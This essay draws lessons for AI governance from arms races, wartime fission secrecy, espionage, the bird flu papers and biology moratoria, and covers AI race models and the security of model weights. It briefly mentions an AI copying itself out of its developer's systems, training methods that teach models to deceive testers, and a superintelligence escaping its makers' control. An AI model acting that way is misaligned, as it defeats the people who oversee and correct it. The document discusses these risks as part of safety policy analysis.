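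Daniel Ellsberg worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. By his account, a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Ellsberg reasoned that Soviet factories could have produced many more in the three years since the first test, so Soviet leaders must have chosen not to build them. His assumption that they were pursuing world conquest, as Hitler had, now looked wrong.

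The analysts had seen what missiles the Soviet Union could build and inferred that it was building them. Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Army and Navy officers had disputed the high estimates, but their superiors sidelined them. The government then classified the correction above Top Secret, so few people outside government could use it. The United States did not slow its missile programme, and within a few years the Soviet Union began a large build-up of its own. The mistaken fear of a race may have helped to start a real one.

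### Rivals who raced in secret

Two well-chosen cases cannot show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. When readers raised this objection, Belfield agreed and said he meant the cases as a caution. The Soviet atomic bomb is an important case of underestimating a rival. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima, and kept it secret. Belfield cites an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. With help from spies, it tested one after four years, on 29 August 1949.

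The Soviet Union and the West each misjudged the other's biological weapons work. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders believed that the United States was ahead and assumed that it would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention. Partly for that reason, they violated the convention themselves and in the 1970s built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, although nobody was racing against them. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the effort until a defector described it in 1989.

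Finding no sign of a rival's programme should reassure a government more if a real programme would be easy to detect. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is racing, and its intelligence services then search and find nothing. That chance falls to about 9% if the services would have detected a real programme 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if they would have detected it 20% of the time.

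### A model of a race to build AI

Some races are real, and the next question is how dangerous they become. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model, with five variables, of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
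- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- µ, the upper limit on capability, is the same for every team.
- *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

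Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and their enmity *e* is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.5, and it will want to because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the follower could not get ahead even by abandoning safety. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity would double its safety to 0.6.

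When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), again capped at 1. Extra teams reduce safety because cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the team bears the added risk only if it would have won anyway. That is less likely when there are more teams.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

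| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing how capable the teams are raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to take them too. There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough relative to risk-taking (a high µ), adding teams makes disaster less likely, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

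This is consistent with Belfield's advice to find out as much as possible about whether a race exists, because the model assumes that every team is already racing and that none can drop out or make an agreement. Within the model, information can therefore affect only how much safety the teams give up. Learning that a rival is not racing would remove the reason to give up any. Evidence about whether a rival has launched a crash programme is therefore very useful, but precise news about who is a few weeks ahead could do harm.

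Spending on safety can also backfire by hastening deployment, as Stafford and co-authors found in one of the models that Hatz reviewed. Suppose an immature system has a 40% chance of causing disaster and a mature one has a 10% chance. A developer worried about its rival is willing to accept a risk of up to 25%, so it waits for the mature system. Safety research then cuts both risks by two-fifths, to 24% and 6%. The developer now releases the immature system, and the risk it takes rises from 10% to 24%. If it had also promised to wait for the mature system, the research would have lowered the risk to 6%, so money for safety works best alongside a limit on the risk that developers may take. In Stafford's model, the danger is also particularly high when rivals are closely matched.

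### When winning may not help the winner

Unlike the United States with the atomic bomb, a state that wins a race to superintelligence might not control what it has built. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. For the advantage to be decisive, progress would have to be very sudden, because rivals could match gradual progress or intervene to stop it. But sudden progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control. A system able to defeat every army could also destroy its makers if it escaped their control. Even if it did not escape, the few people who commanded it could use it to overpower their country's democratic institutions.

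Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back whenever the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

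The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. Suppose a superintelligence under control would be worth 12 to a state that raced alone, and one out of control would be worth 0. If *p* is the chance of losing control, that state's expected payoff is 12 × (1 − *p*). When *p* is below one in six, this exceeds the payoff of 10 from mutual restraint, and the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is higher, they face a trust dilemma, and good evidence that the rival is holding back should be enough to stop the race. Two officials who agree about China's intentions may therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about *p*. The payoffs also have to be those of the leaders who decide, and a leader who expects to gain personally from winning may value it far more than the country should.

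Katzke and Futerman accept that a race could be rational for a frightened government. They imagine that the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence, has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and considers a Chinese system just as bad as losing control. It will go ahead if it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will otherwise build the system, but not if it thinks the chance is 5%. The choice depends on an estimate of a rival's intentions, which American officials got wrong in the 1940s and 1950s.

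In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely discussed case for racing. He argued that with a "healthy lead", the United States could use some of that time to work on safety at the critical moment, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race model gives this some support, since a leader with a larger margin can put more effort into safety and still stay ahead.

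Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence first without attacking, and then accept American terms. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall et al. see little sign that the current administration does. Katzke and Futerman add that China would be most likely to tolerate an American project if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave a safety margin.

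A lead can still be useful despite both replies, because the country that has it can use it to slow down. Sprinting to enlarge the lead is much harder to defend, because it gives the rival a reason to sprint too and may leave the country with less time for safety than it had at the start.

### The United States and China

American leaders talk openly about a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. The Trump administration has said that it seeks "global AI dominance", and the president has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the administration's actions are less consistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a highly capable AI chip, to China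 under certain conditions. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably have blocked those sales.

China's aims are harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies meant to beat China. But Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

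This evidence makes a Chinese sprint less likely, but it is thin. It relies heavily on what China says in public, and a similar test would have missed Stalin's bomb programme in 1946. But a secret programme would be harder to hide today. Katzke and Futerman expect its data centres, energy use and supply chains to reveal it, which would put the chance of detection nearer to 90% than to 20% in the earlier example. More efficient training methods would make a secret programme easier to hide.

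There is also no very reliable measure of how far apart the United States and China are. Amodei, who estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, heads one of the competing companies. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, and outsiders cannot easily test models that a company keeps for its own use. Even a small gap would be ambiguous, because distillation from American models may let Chinese developers stay close without being able to overtake.

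Even if Amodei's figure is right, an American company that paused for half a year would probably lose its place to another American company before a Chinese one caught up, because by his account the leading US developers are much closer to one another than to Chinese ones. The United States can use its lead for safety only if its companies slow down together. There is also much better evidence of competition among these companies than of a Chinese sprint, and they would keep competing even if China stopped. The American government could act on this competition without first settling what China intends.

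### Signs of a misjudged race

The historical cases suggest several warning signs that a government is misjudging its rival. The last two point to underestimating the rival, and the others to overestimating it.

- The estimate describes what the rival could build but offers no evidence that it has committed the money, staff and sites. Analysts made this mistake about Soviet missiles.
- Much of the evidence comes from the rival's own boasts. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that other countries may spend heavily trying to match them.
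- The people who produce the most alarming estimates would gain from a race, and leaders rarely hear from analysts who have seen the same evidence and disagree.
- Secrecy keeps the people doing the work from learning what their own government knows about the rival.
- Nobody can say what discovery would end the programme, or its purpose changes when the rival drops out.
- The rival's leading researchers stop publishing, or it acquires far more chips and electricity than its known products need.
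- A reassuring estimate relies on a single obstacle that the rival might get round. Groves expected a shortage of uranium to hold back the Soviet Union, which found more.

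## Deciding what to publish and what to protect

A government or company that fears a rival has reason to hide what it learns. Secrecy may slow the rival down, but it can also prevent warnings from reaching colleagues, regulators and the public. Physicists had to choose between secrecy and publication in 1939, when university laboratories were still discovering the key facts about fission.

### The attempt to withhold fission research

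Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes the patent as an attempt to control how others used the work. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, who studies nuclear secrecy, says he thinks Szilard wanted to interest British officials enough to fund the research. They declined. Szilard did not yet know which nuclear reaction would work, and the ones he had in mind would have failed.

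The question became urgent in January 1939, when news of fission reached New York. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely, and Szilard by assuming it would work and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and made clear that he was studying fission too, but did not mention secrecy. In mid-March, after weeks without a cable, the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

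Szilard and Fermi's group had just found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission, barely enough for a chain reaction. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, but then asked the journal to delay printing them. Szilard argued that the exact number of neutrons was still worth protecting because it would show whether a chain reaction was possible.

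On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists offered their support, a competing team in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

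Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A press report had also wrongly suggested that the Washington team had announced the crucial result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

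One refusal was enough to defeat the scheme, though Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded the French. Success would probably have gained only months, because the idea was no longer hard to find. Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another.

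Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission in 1939, but the Americans kept publishing. As late as April 1940, the US government's uranium committee only suggested that physicists censor themselves. In June, two scientists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a small group. He promised to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so that physicists would not lose credit for their work. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research.

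The benefits of withholding papers are hard to measure. One withheld paper, which Louis Turner wrote in May 1940, predicted that reactors could make plutonium, a new bomb material. Weart thinks it could have given the Germans an essential clue, but by Ord's account they had the same idea that July. The neptunium paper, which came out before Breit's system started, seems to have done little damage. Soviet scientists used it only in 1943, after spies had told them about plutonium. Withholding papers also revealed information, because Soviet physicists noticed that prominent Americans had stopped appearing in the journals.

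### What the graphite secret was worth

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a neutron. Their figure, 3.0 millibarns, was low enough for graphite to serve as the moderator in such a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but the administrator of the Columbia group sided with Szilard.

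In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. A German calculation had set the highest usable value at 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German programme turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's number might have changed the course of the war.

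Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They show that both sides used a wrong value for how often carbon scatters neutrons, and that Fermi's encouraging figure was almost certainly a mistake. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns. German graphite was also much less pure. Using modern data, Park et al. estimate absorption at 7.7 millibarns in Bothe's graphite, 4.1 in the best American graphite and 3.2 in pure carbon. Most of the difference came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The Americans had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940. A German army review in 1942 recognised the boron problem but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

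Keeping the American measurement secret therefore probably helped less than Weart believed, though it may have helped somewhat. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939. A published measurement that matched his prediction would have given Bothe a good reason to suspect his sample. But Germany would still have had to find and pay for cleaner material in the middle of a war.

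Secrecy inside the German programme may also have harmed its work. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen had found boron in the same graphite. With Hanle's result and a better scattering value, Bothe could have calculated about 5.0 millibarns for carbon, close to the figure the Manhattan Project used.

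Grace's full assessment of Szilard's efforts, published in 2015, found limited or ambiguous success at best, according to Hatz. MIRI, the AI research institute behind the study, reports in its summary, *New report* (2015), that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany was far behind for other reasons. His most lasting achievement may have been the habit of reviewing papers for danger, which gradually grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

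### Spies at Los Alamos

Soviet intelligence infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its remote site, military guards and rules that kept teams apart, protections that journal editors could never offer.

- Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944. He passed on very detailed documents about the implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium.
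- Theodore Hall, an American physicist, described the implosion bomb and the purification of plutonium in October 1944.
- David Greenglass, a machinist, gave details of the shaped explosives and of the device at the bomb's centre that starts the chain reaction.

John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, perhaps before American scientists saw it. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money. They appealed to the good of the world, and some spies were disgusted by any offer of payment. Background checks that look for debts and bribes would have missed such people.

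Some of the most useful secrets were simple. Soviet physicists had thought that a reactor needed enriched uranium, because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. In 1943 they learned from spies that Western reactors would use natural uranium, and almost immediately worked out that the uranium should be arranged in a lattice of separate lumps. Attempts to hide a detail could also draw attention to it. The Smyth Report, the US government's public history of the Manhattan Project, mentioned by mistake that some fission products can stop a reactor's chain reaction. Officials cut the sentence from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions noticed the omission.

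Ord gives one to two years as the usual range for the time espionage saved the Soviet Union. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov put it at one or two years at most, because Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium themselves. Carnegie Corporation (1995) reported that the historian David Holloway thought espionage saved months or even years. A CIA book review goes further and calls the test of August 1949 the direct result of infiltration. That is hard to reconcile with the other estimates, because if spying saved two years, the Soviet Union would still have tested a bomb by about 1951 without it.

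### Can safety work wait until the end?

Ord concludes from this record that research on controlling AI has to proceed alongside research on its capability. Some people have suggested making AI more powerful first and working on safety and control just before it reaches strong general intelligence. Ord argues that even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years of a breakthrough. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time left to work on safety.

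Ord raises the main objection, which is that no other country spied as successfully as the Soviet Union, and it had unusually many sympathisers in Western universities and laboratories. He still guesses that spying will remain effective, and that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did.

Another weakness is that turning a leaked idea into a finished weapon takes a long time. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's detailed documents in October 1945 and needed almost four more years to test a bomb. In AI, the delay depends on what leaks. A rival that steals a training method still needs the chips and time to use it, but one that steals the weights can run the model at once.

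Ord's conclusion still holds despite both objections because, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American developers are only months apart even without spying. Suppose the remaining safety work will take a year and a competitor that steals nothing is four months behind. Even with perfect security, the leader would be eight months short. Starting early also has limits, because researchers can do some of the work only on the powerful system itself. A developer therefore needs both early research and some way to gain time at the end.

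### What secrecy did to the government that imposed it

Zaidi and Dafoe found that secrecy gave General Groves enormous power because he decided who could know what. His opponents could not easily rebut evidence they were not allowed to see. Groves expected the American monopoly to last a long time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run the government's wartime science, expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules stifled them and President Truman believed Groves.

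Secrecy also hampered military planners. A January 1946 plan assumed that the air force would need 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the United States had about seven, but the number was so secret that the officers writing the war plans did not know it.

Secrecy also weakened trust outside the government. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies sharply reduced support for international control, and the public panicked more easily because secrecy kept it from judging what the spies had taken. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy may also have deepened mistrust between Washington and Moscow, although they note that leaders have sometimes used secret talks to make offers that a hostile public would have punished.

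In September 1945, Vannevar Bush warned Truman that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists. Even military planners had expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but it became permanent. Anyone who introduces secrecy rules for AI should set an expiry date and require officials to justify each renewal.

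### The bird flu papers

Biologists had their own dispute over publication in 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each created a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

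In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations, in case someone used them to make the virus. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in birds. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to scientists with a legitimate need. In March the board approved revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

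The board started too late to have much control, because the experiments were over and Fouchier had already described his at a conference. Breit, by contrast, had arranged a review and a list of recipients before most of the sensitive papers reached him. Funders can intervene even earlier, as the US government did when it later paused funding for such experiments. No known attack has used the ferret papers, but this is weak evidence about how dangerous it was to publish them, because an attack would take only one capable and malicious reader.

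### What AI developers can keep secret

Model weights are the best candidate for secrecy because, unlike the idea for a bomb, they are far too large for an employee to memorise. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. Such limits could hinder both thieves and an AI that tried to copy itself out, a danger that nuclear weapons do not pose. But Anthropic did not claim that its security standard at the time would stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, including through insiders, as the Soviet Union did with Fuchs in the Manhattan Project.

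Designs and methods are harder to protect. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centre software while working with Chinese start-ups. Rivals may not need to steal a method once they know it works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to train one. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described its training. Ord notes that Hiroshima similarly proved that an atomic bomb was feasible.

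Customers can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for ordinary heavy use. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures. Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, but outside researchers then lose evidence that might reveal deception.

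Developers who plan to release a model's weights have to test it first. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that this copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. This is a much better test than questioning the normal version, since users can strip out safeguards. But it covers only the methods OpenAI thought to try, and someone may find a better one after the release. Open weights also benefit safety, because independent researchers can study and alter the model without the company's permission. The case for releasing weights is strong for models well short of dangerous abilities, but very weak for anything close to superintelligence.

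### What safety needs shared

If a developer finds that a training method teaches its models to deceive testers, hiding this protects nobody, because competitors may be using the same method. Bothe's experience with boron shows that a warning can fail to reach the person who needs it. Developers also need to learn about one another's accidents, and governments need to know that a dangerous ability exists even if they never see the instructions for using it.

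Some findings are useful for safety, but their details are dangerous to publish. Software security has a working compromise, in which researchers tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish after a deadline, often 90 days. METR's review of Anthropic is another compromise, since the evaluators saw evidence that the company withheld from the public. Such arrangements work only if the people given access are free to disagree and to publish their conclusions, freedoms that Groves's opponents lacked.

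The table below applies these lessons to a developer of frontier models. The developer should decide who will receive its results, and by when, before it knows what they are, because it has less to gain from hiding them at that point.

| Information | Who should receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a frontier model | Only the staff who need them; outside evaluators can test the model under supervision but take no copy | From the start of training |
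| Weights of a much weaker model | Anyone | After outside testers have tried and failed to make altered copies dangerous |
| Methods that mainly increase capability | Staff who need them and government evaluators | As the work proceeds, with a fixed date for reviewing the secrecy |
| Ways of defeating safeguards | Affected developers first, then other researchers | Immediately for developers; after a repair or a deadline for everyone else |
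| Instructions for mass-casualty weapons | The few officials and specialists who are building defences | Immediately, with no general publication |
| The fact that a model has a dangerous ability | Government and outside evaluators, then the public | Before release or wide use inside the company |
| Safety methods, including those that failed | All developers and researchers | As soon as reviewers have removed dangerous details |
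| Serious accidents and escapes | Regulators and other developers, then the public | Within days, with a public account within weeks |
| Evidence of how fast AI is speeding up AI research | Independent evaluators who may publish their conclusions | At regular intervals, and before any large increase in automation |

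## Pausing dangerous research

Rules about who may read a result matter only after someone has done the research. In 1974 a group of biologists tried to act earlier by asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had agreed on how to do them safely. People who propose pausing AI often cite this moratorium and the Asilomar meeting that ended it.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

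In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but he called off the experiment after other scientists warned him of the risk. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms, so one laboratory's restraint was no longer enough to prevent risky experiments. Scientists who heard him speak asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and Berg agreed to lead a committee.

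The committee's eight members met for a day in April 1974. According to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), they all thought it too dangerous to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or to insert DNA from animal viruses. They disagreed about experiments that inserted random fragments of animal DNA, which made up much more of the research. In a letter published that July, they and several colleagues asked scientists to stop the toxin, resistance and virus experiments, but only to think carefully before doing the ones with animal DNA.

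The letter had no legal force, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that scientists everywhere complied. The British Medical Research Council essentially banned the same experiments. One company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the work Berg's group wanted to stop.

The conference met in February 1975 with 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Some biologists did not want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the moratorium became a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions to match. One working group proposed six classes, from Class I, for gene exchanges that already happen in nature and do no significant harm, to Class VI, for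 experiments too dangerous to do. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed using bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks, and made compliance a condition of funding. Companies followed them voluntarily. Because of the rules, a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene in 1978 had to travel to a high-containment laboratory in England. The company Genentech built the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated as less risky, and made human insulin first. NIH began relaxing the rules that year as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they placed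 few limits on recombinant DNA research.

### Why scientists kept to it

The moratorium was unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many of the American ones depended on NIH money. The halt lasted only seven months, and everyone knew a conference would reconsider it. Many scientists also believed the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

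They also had no military reason to hurry, because the United States had already given up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union had not, and at about the time of Berg's letter it was setting up a secret organisation to apply molecular biology to weapons. The moratorium among university scientists did not restrain this work.

The episode is weak evidence that the precautions would have prevented a disaster, because the feared dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. Grace uses an example to show that the value of precautions depends on the size of the danger. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the risk. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay the destruction by only about a month.

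Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped the whole field if it had looked too dangerous. They wanted to get back to their experiments, and many thought it wrong to constrain science. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers will give up a few experiments for several months when they expect to resume. They would have to give up far more if the most valuable work in their field were halted for a long time.

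### The people and questions left out

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. They invited one member of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger colleague he suggested. Participants therefore debated how to do the research safely and hardly discussed whether to do it. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that they considered only experiments scientists wanted to do, and ignored misuse and commercial uses.

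Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's main legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves. He thinks this model protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually led to "reactive distrust". However, a narrow agenda makes agreement easier. Grace notes that a similar process for stem cell research failed, apparently because the main disputes were not scientific.

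Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the public could have taken part without wrecking the research. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After months of hearings, the board let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

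The omissions would matter more for AI. Developers are the right people to ask how a training run might go wrong, but they have no special claim to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, who would command it, or how armed forces may use it.

### Later halts in biology

Biologists and governments have tried several other halts since Asilomar, with mixed results.

| Halt | What stopped | Who enforced it | Length | Result |
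|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu research, 2012 | Experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | The scientists who signed | Planned for 60 days; lasted a year | Signatories complied, then resumed |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Federal funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Federal funders | Three years | Officials replaced it with case-by-case review |
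| Second US pause, 2025 | Federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" | Federal funders, under a presidential order | Until officials write a new policy | NIH flagged dozens of projects; officials missed the deadline |
| Heritable gene editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Professional norms, then criminal law in some countries | No fixed end | One scientist broke it in 2018 |
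| Human cloning | Births of cloned people | National laws | No fixed end | No verified birth |
| Mirror life | Creation of mirror-image bacteria | Scientists and funders, voluntarily | Until strong evidence of safety | No known attempt close to success |

The bird flu pause began during the dispute over publishing the ferret experiments. Thirty-nine scientists, including the heads of both teams, promised to stop such work for 60 days so that governments could consider the risks. They extended the pause until January 2013, when they judged that enough countries had rules in place. So the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when it was safe to restart. That August, some of them announced plans for similar experiments on another strain, H7N9.

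The American funding pause of 2014, which followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, had more independent supervision. During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, an advisory board held public meetings, and the health department wrote a procedure for reviewing proposals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. The pause did not bind researchers who used private or foreign money.

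Officials also struggled to decide which experiments the pause covered, because they had to predict what each one would produce. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause applied to a bat coronavirus project run partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They let the project continue after the American organisation that held the grant argued that the pause did not apply. The Biden administration later wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump ordered a new pause the day before and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

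Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was broad public agreement. Almost every scientist accepted this norm, but it did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had worked in secret in an ordinary laboratory, with forged ethical approval, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans gave no public warning. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Nobody has confirmed a birth from another team's work, but in 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study the technique.

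The halt to human cloning has lasted much longer, although the United States still has no federal law against it. Dolly the sheep, whose birth scientists announced in 1997, was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Cloning a person would probably cause many miscarriages and birth defects, most people find the idea repugnant, and a government would gain almost nothing from it.

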